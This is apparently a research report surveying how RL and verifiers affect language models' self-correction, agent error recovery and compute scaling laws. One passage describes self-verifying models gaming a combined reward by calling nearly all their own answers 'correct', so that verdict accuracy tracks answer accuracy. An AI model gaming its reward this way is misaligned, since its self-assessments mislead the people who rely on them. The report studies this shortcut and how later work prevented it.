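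The most important result for training compute comes from a generator that Wu and Raghunathan had trained with standard RL until it stopped improving. More standard RL gave no gain, but the same number of extra steps with the verifier in the loop raised its first-attempt accuracy, measured without the verifier's help, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. After 20 rounds of revision, accuracy on the hardest problems reached 27.3%, compared with 16.1% for the generator given more standard RL.

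During this training, the verifier's weights stayed fixed, and the generator received a reward only if its last answer was right. Lin and colleagues had argued that such a reward weakens the incentive to get the first answer right, but first answers improved here. This is probably because standard RL provides no learning signal on a problem when every attempt fails, and the verifier's comments can turn some of those failures into successes.

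The comparison matches training steps more closely than compute. In a step with the verifier, the generator may write several solutions and the verifier comments on each, so the step probably takes more compute than a step of standard RL. Training the verifier also takes compute. Standard RL had already leveled off, so more compute would probably not have closed the gap, but the result doesn't show how much each additional operation improves accuracy.

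A further run shows how much of the improvement depends on the better verifier. In this version, the generator commented on its own solutions during training, and neither the generator nor a verifier ever saw a reference solution. Rewards still came from checking final answers. The figures below combine the two sets of problems:

| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds | Gain from revision (points) |
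|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL until it stopped improving | 23.7% | 30.4% | 6.7 |
| Then RL with its own comments | 29.8% | 39.4% | 9.6 |
| Then RL from half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% | 9.4 |
| Then RL with the trained verifier | 31.2% | 43.3% | 12.1 |

First attempts improved by 7.5 points, and 6.1 of those points came without the trained verifier. Most of the improvement therefore comes from practicing revision during training, regardless of where the comments come from. The trained verifier matters more after 20 rounds, when it adds 3.9 points.

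Wu and Raghunathan report accuracy by round but not fix or break rates. The earlier bound, ρ ≥ Δ / (1 − a), still gives a minimum for the share of wrong first answers that were right after 20 rounds. This minimum is 8.8% after standard RL, 13.7% after training with the model's own comments and 17.6% after training with the verifier. The actual fix rates could be higher if revision also broke right answers. These rates are for the generator and verifier working together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

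The system also has to beat independent attempts. At each number of revisions, Wu and Raghunathan compared the result with the verifier's choice from the same number of fresh solutions. Revision did better with the original generator and with the one trained in the loop, but fresh solutions did better with the generator that had only standard RL. Standard RL had improved that model's first attempts without teaching it to use comments, so the extra training made revision a worse use of inference compute.

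Small verifiers may be enough. With the original generator, a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier gave 26.4% on the hard problems, close to the 27.4% from the trained 8-billion-parameter verifier. A trained 1.7-billion-parameter verifier gave 21.7%, about the same as the untrained 8-billion-parameter model.

### Teaching a model to judge its own answers

A verifier can also be the same model that writes the answers. Training it to judge them creates a new reward to exploit, since a model that usually answers correctly can score well by always saying "correct." Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, observed this in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each response contained a solution followed by a verdict on it, which earned one combined reward:

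| Answer | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "Correct" | 1 |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0.5 |
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 0.25 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | 0 |

Early in training, the models nearly always called their own answers correct, so their verdicts became more accurate only because their answers did. When the answers began improving more slowly, the models started to identify their mistakes, and the accuracy of their verdicts rose again.

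The rewards help explain the delay. At 60% accuracy, a model that always says "correct" earns 0.60 on average, while one with perfect judgment earns 0.70, so learning to recognize errors adds at most 0.10. Verdict accuracy would improve steadily during this early phase even for a model that had learned nothing about judging.

The same problem affects the final scores. Pan and colleagues report that the 1.5-billion-parameter model judged 91.7% of its answers correctly on AIME 2024. But only 4.6% of its answers were right, so calling every answer incorrect would have scored 95.4%. Averaged over five tests, the three models' verdicts were about 4 to 6 points more accurate than the best constant verdict for each test. The 7-billion-parameter model had clearly learned to tell right answers from wrong ones on MATH-500, where its verdicts were 88.3% accurate and a constant verdict would have scored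 77.4%.

FABSVer has the model write the solution and the verdict together, and it took 51% to 71% of the GPU-hours of RISE, an earlier method that generates verdicts separately. This RISE is unrelated to Qu and colleagues' method of the same name. In FABSVer, the verdict comes at the end of the response, so the model doesn't use it to correct anything.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, prevented the shortcut by giving the model equal numbers of right and wrong answers to judge. They then asked whether learning to judge also improves a model's answers. Some models trained for 1,000 steps only on judging their own solutions, with no reward for solving problems. Others trained only on answering, or combined the two. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

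| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Judging for 400 steps, then answering for 600 | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating between the two | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Training a model only to judge solutions improved its answers about as much as training it to answer did. The models trained to judge also wrote much less. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 when trained to answer. But 1,000 steps of this training took more computation than the table suggests, because the model first had to generate the solutions it would judge.

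Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to answer problems doesn't teach a model to judge solutions. Their results support this better for the smaller models than for the largest. On solutions written by another model, training to answer raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's judging accuracy only from 45.6% to 45.9%, while training to judge raised it to 62.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training to answer raised accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as high as the 69.5% from training to judge.

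They also tested whether the models could recover from errors in partly written solutions. GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into the reasoning for 1,545 problems, and each model continued from there. The model trained to judge reached the right answer much more often than the original model or the one trained to answer. This is the paper's most direct evidence that learning to judge helps with repair, but the errors were injected, and Wu, Kapur and colleagues found that how a model handles injected errors is a poor guide to how it handles its own.

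### Judging first in a larger model

In the small models, training on answers after the judging stage added almost nothing over training on judging alone. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, 2026) got a better result with Seed-OSS-36B on competitive programming. They first used RL to train the model to judge about 160,000 candidate programs, which they had labeled right or wrong by running tests. They then used RL to train it to write programs.

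The model already accepted about 96% of the correct programs at the start of this stage. It got better at rejecting incorrect ones, and the share of its accepted programs that were correct rose from about 78% to 89%.

The judging stage also improved the model's own programs before it received any RL on writing them. It solved about 26% of problems with one attempt, compared with 20% for a model that had only supervised fine-tuning. But with 256 attempts per problem, both models solved 57% to 59% of the problems at least once. Learning to judge made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but didn't noticeably increase how many it could solve.

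RL on writing programs then raised accuracy to about 38%, whereas a run without the judging stage leveled off at about 33%. Both runs used about 70,000 tokens per answer at that point, so longer answers don't explain the difference. Training compute might explain it, because the comparison doesn't hold compute constant and the judging stage drew its candidate programs from earlier RL runs. But the run without judging had stopped improving, which suggests that more of the same training would not have brought it to 38%. The run that began with judging kept improving when its length limit rose from 90,000 to 120,000 tokens.

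Zhang and colleagues also trained a version on the full cycle of writing, judging and revising, with a separate reward for each step. Its first attempts were less accurate, at 34% compared with 38% for a model trained on the skills separately. When both could use millions of tokens per problem to judge and revise many attempts, it reached about 61%, compared with 60% for the other model. Training in a loop improved first attempts in Wu and Raghunathan's experiment, but their generator had already finished standard RL. Zhang and colleagues' model went straight from training on judging to training on the full cycle.

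## Recovering from mistakes during long tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running a command, and reading the results. Fix and break rates describe one revision of one answer, so they don't apply well to agents. A coding agent that installs the wrong version of a library at step 5 will see different error messages at step 6 and face different choices at step 20. To recover, it has to undo the mistake while there is still time.

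Agents can have little time to recover from a mistake. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. Half of the runs had reached their decisive error by step 7, and half had reached the point of no recovery by about step 12. But half showed no outward sign of trouble until about step 16. The labels rely on hindsight, and "no recovery" means only that the agent didn't recover, though it might have been able to.

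The environment can also reveal a mistake, which gives an agent an advantage over a model revising without outside information. How much this helps depends on how obvious the evidence is. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in tools used by six models. The models reacted to 91.3% of the faults that produced an error message but only 58.8% of those that returned a plausible wrong value. Prompting the models to check after every tool call did not close this gap. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had no fault.

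Agents often ignore evidence they already have. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and found evidence against the agent's mistaken belief in 72% of them. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. An AI model labeled the runs, and because all of them failed, we can't tell from them how often such evidence leads to a recovery.

### How errors compound

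Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and any error ruins the task. It completes N steps with probability p^N. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to give the task length at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

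For 50% success at 99% accuracy, H is about 69 steps. Raising accuracy to 99.5% doubles it to about 138.

Now suppose the agent still makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs half of those errors before they do harm. Then only 0.5% of steps cause lasting damage, and the agent completes the 100-step task 61% of the time. In this simple model, repairing half of the errors raises the completion rate as much as making half as many errors would.

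Wang and colleagues also account for errors that become permanent if they aren't repaired in time. In their example, an agent makes an error on 3% of steps, and each unrepaired error has a 5% chance per step of becoming permanent. Without repairs, the agent has about an 11% chance of getting through 100 steps without a permanent error. With a 25% chance per step of repairing an outstanding error, it has about a 64% chance.

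Real agents may not fail at a constant rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant rate fitted one set of tasks well, but in 2026 he concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that success curves alone can't establish this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose agents have a 5% chance of failing at each step in half of the tasks and a 0.1% chance in the other half. The average failure rate starts at 2.55%. After 100 steps, nearly all the runs that haven't failed are on the easier tasks, so the average is about 0.13%, even though the rate never changed within any task.

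The same problem affects estimates of how much a failure harms the next attempt. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) fitted a model to software-repair results and estimated that leaving a failed attempt in the agent's context made errors 7.1 times as likely per step. The estimate is based on three attempts succeeding less often than independent attempts would have, but a mix of easy and hard tasks could also produce that shortfall. To isolate the effect of past errors, an experimenter has to vary them while keeping the task the same.

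### How past errors lead to new ones

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists 100 words, each with a number. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one early error doesn't by itself make every later turn wrong.

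Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy per turn fell as the task continued. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy fell somewhat because the conversation was longer. This decline was smaller in larger models and almost absent in those with more than 200 billion parameters.

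The models became less accurate at turn 100 as the number of wrong answers in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and even the largest models showed it when they answered without written reasoning. This may happen because pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer.

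The accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have trained the models to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation of the text. They also note that the software removes reasoning in earlier turns from the conversation, which may let the models approach each turn afresh.

This is weak evidence about training compute, because turning the reasoning mode on adds inference compute without changing the weights. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not prevent self-conditioning, which suggests that training matters, but that test used a different model family and artificial reasoning in the history. A model can also resist past errors without repairing them, for example by adding the next number correctly to a total that is still wrong.

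Sinha and colleagues also tried prompting the models to check their previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma 3 improved at first, but the checks filled its context window sooner, and its accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns in the conversation worked better, but it suits this task unusually well because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns.

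Removing errors from an agent's history can do harm when their effects remain in the environment. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents after they had saved a wrong value and let another model take over. The new model got 66% of the remaining targets right when a note described the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative. When the history falsely showed that the agent had saved the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%.

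Self-conditioning also seems to occur in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues searched labeled failures on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of those on each benchmark resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough, since an agent may also repeat its mistakes because the task is too hard for it.

### What RL improves in an agent

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated the quality of individual actions from recovery. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, rewarding only success on the whole task. In FrozenLake, the agent must find its way across a grid. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees the test results and can revise the program, with a limit of 10 turns.

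They collected intermediate situations from runs by the original and trained models, then had both models choose 16 actions in each situation. For FrozenLake, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterward. For code, they used the share of tests that the program passed. They then repeated the comparison just after an injected error, and also let both models continue to the end of the task:

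| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Situations where the RL model's actions were better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, after an injected error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Original model's success when continuing after the error | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| RL model's success when continuing after the error | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The RL model's advantage over the original model appeared after errors and late in a run. In ordinary situations, its actions were no better on average. The difference in action quality between ordinary situations and errors is more convincing evidence of better recovery than the success rates alone, because the RL model might also have finished more tasks from the same points without an injected error.

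The injected errors were a random move away from the goal in FrozenLake and a smaller model's damaging edit in DeepCoder-MT. Injected errors can differ from a model's own, as they did in single-answer tests, and Zhu and colleagues call these situations proxies. A test on real mistakes gave a similar result. Starting from 191 points where one of the two models had made a faulty tool call, the RL model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original model. That difference is about three standard errors.

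During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for the whole task rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues measured action quality by testing every checkpoint on the same 512 situations. They found the same pattern on FrozenLake.

Part of the decline on code could come from how Zhu and colleagues scored actions. A program that fails many tests may still produce useful feedback, but it receives a low score. FrozenLake doesn't have this problem because its scores account for later moves. In both tasks, the 512 situations came from the original model's runs, and a trained agent may rarely encounter them. Zhu and colleagues did not test recovery at each checkpoint, so their curves don't show when it improved or whether more training would have improved it further.

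### When there are few turns or no way back

An agent that relies on recovery needs enough turns to recover. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a measure from Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, the probability that at least one of K runs succeeds within T turns. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight runs. Mixed-limit RL varies the number of turns allowed during training:

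| Task and turns allowed | Original model | Standard RL | Mixed-limit RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 25% of the full limit | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
| FrozenLake, full limit | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT, 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepCoder-MT, full limit | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| Tool calls (BFCL), 25% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| Tool calls (BFCL), full limit | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
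| Database queries, 25% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
| Database queries, full limit | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

With a quarter of the turns, standard RL no longer helped on database queries and hurt performance on the other tasks. The harm was larger for Qwen3-8B on code, where the share of tasks solved fell from 42.8% to 31.5%. The short limit did not make the code tasks impossible, since a single submission can in principle solve any of them.

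More turns don't guarantee recovery. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on business tasks of different lengths. After failing a check, agents passed it within seven more tries 87.9% of the time in the shortest tasks and 73.0% of the time in tasks about 16 times as long. In the longest tasks, 54% of failed final answers came from agents that had met less than a quarter of their goals and still had more than half of their tool calls left.

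Recovery also doesn't help when an action can't be undone, such as sending a message to the wrong person. To take an invented example, suppose training raises an agent's error rate from 1% to 2% of steps, but also raises the share of errors it repairs from 50% to 80%. If every error is repairable, success on a 100-step task rises from 61% to 67%. If a fifth of the errors are permanent and the agent repairs the same shares of the rest, success falls from 55% to 49%. So the training pattern that Zhu and colleagues found could make an agent better at some jobs and worse at others, depending on how many of its errors are permanent.

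An attempted repair can cause permanent harm. In *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), an action sometimes succeeds but the confirmation never arrives. Wang and colleagues report that simply retrying in this situation duplicated the action's effects in 53% of trials, so an agent retrying a payment may pay twice.

### Rewarding good steps and varying the turn limit

A natural remedy is process rewards, which score each action as well as the final result. When Zhu and colleagues used the exact value of each FrozenLake move as a reward, the trained model performed much better under tight turn limits. GiGPO, which credits individual actions by comparing runs that pass through the same situation, also helped. A model trained with GiGPO solved 38.4% of the FrozenLake tasks with a quarter of the turns, compared with 28.7% for standard RL.

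These methods worked less well where good actions were harder to identify. Runs on a small grid often pass through the same square, but two coding runs seldom reach the same program. With a quarter of the turns on DeepCoder-MT, GiGPO solved 28.8% of the tasks, below the original model's 34.0%. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol score each action from 0 to 10, but the scores weren't consistently useful as rewards in the more realistic tasks.

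Their own method, BudgetMix, leaves the reward unchanged. For each training problem, it picks a random turn limit between 10% and 100% of the full limit, in steps of 10%, and the prompt includes the number of turns remaining. All 16 runs on that problem share the limit, and any run that doesn't finish within it earns zero. Short limits favor getting early actions right, but the agent can still practice recovery when the limit is long.

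Across two model sizes, three RL algorithms and four tasks, BudgetMix beat standard RL by an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the turn limit, 5.3 at half, 4.0 at three quarters and about one at the full limit. The quality of single actions stayed stable or rose slightly during training.

Some of the gain under tight limits may arise because the standard models trained only with the full limit, never with prompts that allowed far fewer turns. The gain probably doesn't come from extra training compute, because both methods generated the same number of runs per problem and the average limit under BudgetMix was only about 55% of the full one.

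## Fitting a curve against compute

Measurements at a few points in training can show that a model got better at revising, but not how much it would improve with the next tenfold increase in compute. To forecast that, a researcher fits a curve to scores from early in a run and extends it. Several groups have done this for accuracy after RL, and their methods could also work for self-correction.

### The sigmoid

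Khatri and colleagues propose this curve for RL on a fixed model with fixed training data:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the model's accuracy on held-out problems after training compute C. It follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, rising slowly, then steeply, then leveling off.

R₀ is the accuracy before RL, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as compute grows, so A − R₀ is the most that RL can add with a given recipe. C_mid is the compute at which accuracy has risen by half that amount.

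B sets the steepness of the curve. At twice C_mid, the model has made 67% of the gain if B is 1 and 80% if B is 2. Below C_mid, a higher B means a smaller share of the gain, so at half of C_mid the model has made 33% if B is 1 and 20% if B is 2. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81 times as much compute if B is 1 and nine times as much if B is 2.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Their first comparisons of design choices ran for about 4,000 GPU-hours each, later ones for 16,000, and the longest run for 100,000. They held out 1,000 mathematics problems from the training set and had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because accuracy rises almost linearly during that period and unstable recipes can behave erratically.

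They judged the curve by how well it predicted later training. In the longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the next 50,000. It put the ceiling at 64.5%, whether the fit began at 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, put the ceiling at 100% with the earlier start and 74% with the later one. When they repeated a shorter run three times, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points either way, so they treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

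### Ceiling and speed

A change to the training recipe can raise the ceiling or only bring the model to it sooner. The table gives some of the fitted values for the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend, with an 8-billion-parameter model unless stated:

| Recipe | Ceiling (A) | Midpoint (C_mid), GPU-hours | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer answers (up to about 32,000 tokens) | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
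| Larger batches (2,048 answers per step) | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer answers and larger batches raise the ceiling but slow early progress. At 10,000 GPU-hours, the standard run has made 93% of its eventual gain, while the run with longer answers has made only 44%, so a comparison that stopped there would favor the recipe with the lower ceiling. Studies of self-correction that compare methods after one fixed amount of training could make the same mistake.

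The choice of loss function and the numerical precision of the model's last layer also affected the ceiling. Higher precision raised it from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe. The methods for averaging the loss over answers and scaling advantages mainly affected the speed.

This division isn't fixed. In the finished recipe, going back to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling. The paper is also inconsistent about the effects of the schedule for generating answers and updating the model. The abstract lists this schedule among the choices that mainly affect speed, but an appendix says it also changes the ceiling.

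### When a straight line fits as well

The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. Two papers from 2026 therefore also use a log-linear law, which can be written as

R(C) = R_ref + b · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

where R_ref is the accuracy at a reference compute C_ref, and each tenfold increase in compute adds b. Between a quarter and three quarters of the total gain, the tangent at the sigmoid's midpoint is off by at most 2.5% of that gain. If B is 1, this stretch covers a ninefold increase in compute, so many training runs never leave it.

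Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to two RL runs of Qwen3-14B, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. They fitted the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice the fitted compute. The laws predicted mathematics scores and the average score well, but predicted coding and planning scores less reliably. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The run that included code began to level off, and the sigmoid predicted its later scores better on most tests.

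The two laws were almost indistinguishable up to step 200, so a good fit doesn't show that the ceiling is right. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the mathematics run reached 35.3% at step 200. The fitted sigmoid had a ceiling of 100%, the highest value the procedure allowed, and a midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours. The data showed no sign of leveling off, so the fit could not determine a ceiling.

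B also depends on how the experimenter measures compute. For the mathematics run on AIME 2025, B was 1.71 when fitted against GPU-hours and 3.05 when fitted against training steps, partly because answers grew longer and later steps took more time. The fitted ceiling was nearly the same (26.2% and 25.9%). Steepness can therefore be compared between runs only if compute is measured the same way in each.

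The curve also depends on the model's pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then applied RL on puzzles. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, and found that models with lower pretraining loss, meaning they predicted held-out human moves better, performed better after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and performance after RL had a magnitude of 0.93 at the lowest RL compute they considered and 0.99 at the highest. Models that had seen more pretraining tokens also improved faster during RL.

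Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, using checkpoints from 10 billion to 200 billion pretraining tokens. A curve fitted to one base model may therefore not apply to another. The curve's shape also depends on the metric. In the larger chess models, RL kept raising the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, but the share solved at least once in 16 attempts stayed nearly flat.

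### What RL costs compared with inference

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, 2025) estimates that RL needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Ord took the slopes from OpenAI's published charts of its reasoning models' accuracy on AIME. For o1, 100 times as much RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 shows a similar slope for RL, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

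The 10,000 is a round number. Going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times as much RL compute at the rate on the o1 chart, and about 7,400 times as much at the rate on the later chart. Ord acknowledges that the training curves come from one company and one kind of test, and that other developers usually keep such data confidential. The results of Khatri and colleagues suggest another limit, since the slope depends on the recipe and a better recipe could reduce the compute RL needs. If o1's answers grew longer during training, some of the gain on the RL chart would come from inference compute.

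If Ord's rule holds, doubling inference compute improves performance about as much as quadrupling RL compute. A round of revision roughly doubles inference compute, so it could be an alternative to a large amount of extra training. But the developer has to pay for revision every time the model answers, rather than once as with training.

### No published law for correction

All of these curves describe answer accuracy. No published law appears to relate the correction gain Δ, the fix rate ρ or the break rate δ to RL compute.

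The closest measurements of repair come from pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. It gave each checkpoint reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added "Wait," and measured how often the checkpoint then reached the right answer. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.84 with the logarithm of pretraining compute on six tests with injected errors, but only 0.09 to 0.69 when the errors were the models' own.

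To test how well models correct their own errors, Essential AI used only problems that every checkpoint of a given size had answered wrong. This kept the problems the same within each size, but it made them hard and left as few as 41 in a set. On every test, compute correlated more closely with how often the model openly pointed out a mistake than with how often it reached the right answer (0.73 and 0.09 on TriviaQA). Reflection therefore increased more regularly with pretraining than successful correction did. These correlations don't show how large the improvement was or where it would level off. The tests also included only problems the models had answered wrong, so they couldn't measure how often a model changes a right answer to a wrong one.

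Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, come closer to a scaling law, but for models that choose among their own answers rather than revise them. Each model wrote 128 answers to each problem, scored them and kept the ones it scored highly. The researchers then divided the gain in accuracy by the room for improvement. With some scoring methods, this relative gain rose with pretraining compute, and they conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The raw gain in accuracy showed no such trend. They compared finished models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one training run.

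*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) also comes close to fitting a curve for self-correction against compute. It models a language model's abilities to solve problems and verify solutions as exponential curves over training epochs, or passes through the data. Neither ability is the same as repairing an answer, and an epoch can take any amount of compute.

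A law that does use the fix and break rates applies to inference. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assume that both rates stay constant from one round of revision to the next. In this report's notation, accuracy after t rounds is then

a_t = U − (1 − ρ − δ)^t · (U − a), with U = ρ / (ρ + δ)

The limit U is the break-even point. The formula closely matched five rounds of revision across eight models.

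Constant rates are a strong assumption, however. SCoRe's accuracy on MATH rose from 60% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second, then rose only slightly more before leveling off. With the rates measured for SCoRe, the formula predicts 81% by the tenth attempt. If the rates can change from one attempt to the next with fixed weights, they are even less likely to stay constant while training changes the weights.

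### When both accuracies rise and the gain shrinks

It might seem natural to fit the sigmoid directly to Δ, but an invented example shows how that can fail. Suppose accuracy on first attempts follows a sigmoid with R₀ = 0.50, A = 0.80 and C_mid = 1,000. Accuracy after revision follows another, with R₀ = 0.40, A = 0.84 and C_mid = 500. B is 1 for both. Revision thus starts out harmful but improves sooner and reaches a higher ceiling:

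| Training compute | First attempt | After revision | Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 40.0% | −10.0 |
| 100 | 52.7% | 47.3% | −5.4 |
| 1,000 | 65.0% | 69.3% | +4.3 |
| 3,000 | 72.5% | 77.7% | +5.2 |
| 10,000 | 77.3% | 81.9% | +4.6 |
| Limit | 80.0% | 84.0% | +4.0 |

Both accuracies rise throughout, yet Δ peaks at a compute of about 2,500 and then declines. A sigmoid can only rise or only fall, so it can't fit both the rise and the decline. If the experimenter stopped at 3,000 and fitted a sigmoid to Δ, the curve would probably level off above 5 points. An experimenter who saw only the later checkpoints might conclude that training was making the model worse at revising.

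That conclusion could be wrong. If the break rate is 2% from 1,000 onward, these accuracies imply a fix rate of 16% at 1,000, 24% at 3,000 and 27% at 10,000. In that case, the model keeps getting better at fixing wrong answers, and Δ falls because fewer of them remain. But the same accuracies would fit a break rate of 5% at 3,000 and 2% at 10,000, in which case the fix rate falls from 32% to 27%. Telling the two cases apart requires counting fixes and breaks.

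The limit of Δ is also hard to estimate. It equals the difference between the two ceilings, 4 points here. If each ceiling has an error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the difference has an error of about 2.8 points. Measuring both attempts on the same problems and checkpoints should reduce that error, since a lucky run is likely to raise both accuracies.

### How to run the study

The experimenter should first choose a measure of compute, either arithmetic operations or GPU-hours on identical hardware. The total should include the compute used to generate every answer for training and to train any verifier. Checkpoints should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For example, twelve checkpoints, each with 1.4 times the compute of the one before, cover the range from 250 to about 10,000 GPU-hours. The untrained model's scores are the starting values. The run has to continue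 until the scores begin to level off, or the ceiling can't be estimated from the fit.

One run isn't enough, because random variation in a run affects all of its checkpoints. Khatri and colleagues used three runs to estimate their error. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), which studied game-playing agents, used ten random seeds for each configuration when comparing model sizes. Three seeds are a reasonable minimum for a language model. To estimate a curve's uncertainty, the experimenter should resample whole runs and refit the curve, instead of treating every checkpoint as an independent observation.

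At each checkpoint, the model answers and revises the same held-out problems under the same prompt and length limits. The experimenter counts right first answers, fixes and breaks, and also counts unreadable answers because, as Chen and colleagues warn, a change in format can distort the other three rates. Each checkpoint should also revise a fixed set of saved wrong answers.

The next step is to fit a, ρ and δ separately, then combine the fitted values using the formula for Δ. The sigmoid can also fit a falling break rate, with A below R₀. But a rate may rise and then fall, or not change, so the experimenter should compare the sigmoid with a straight line and a constant. If all three fit the data about equally well, the forecast should include all of them.

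The choice of metric can determine whether a forecast works. Zheng and colleagues found that their agents' average game score did not extrapolate well to more compute. A rating based on which agent scored higher in the same game did extrapolate well, rising linearly with the logarithm of compute.

Each fit should give more weight to checkpoints with more relevant answers. With 1,000 problems and one answer to each, the invented model has 275 wrong first answers at a compute of 3,000 and 227 at 10,000. If its fix rate, which is measured only on those wrong answers, rises from 24% to 27%, the standard error of that change is about 4 points, so a single run could easily miss the improvement, even though 1,000 problems are plenty for measuring first-attempt accuracy.

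A control run starts from the same model and uses the same total compute for standard RL, with no training in revision. The experimenter then measures a, ρ and δ in both runs and compares the curves. If ρ rises equally in both, training in revision did not cause the improvement. The experimenter should also compare the final accuracies at equal inference compute, allowing the control model to use its share to generate independent answers and take a vote.

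Finally, the experimenter should keep a later checkpoint out of the fit and write down a prediction before testing it. If the fit ends at 10,000 GPU-hours, a checkpoint at 20,000 matches the twofold range over which the language-model forecasts have been accurate. The prediction should give a range for each of a, ρ, δ and Δ, and it should be more accurate than assuming nothing changes after 10,000. If the predicted range for ρ includes its value at 10,000, the experimenter can't conclude from the curve that more training will improve repair.
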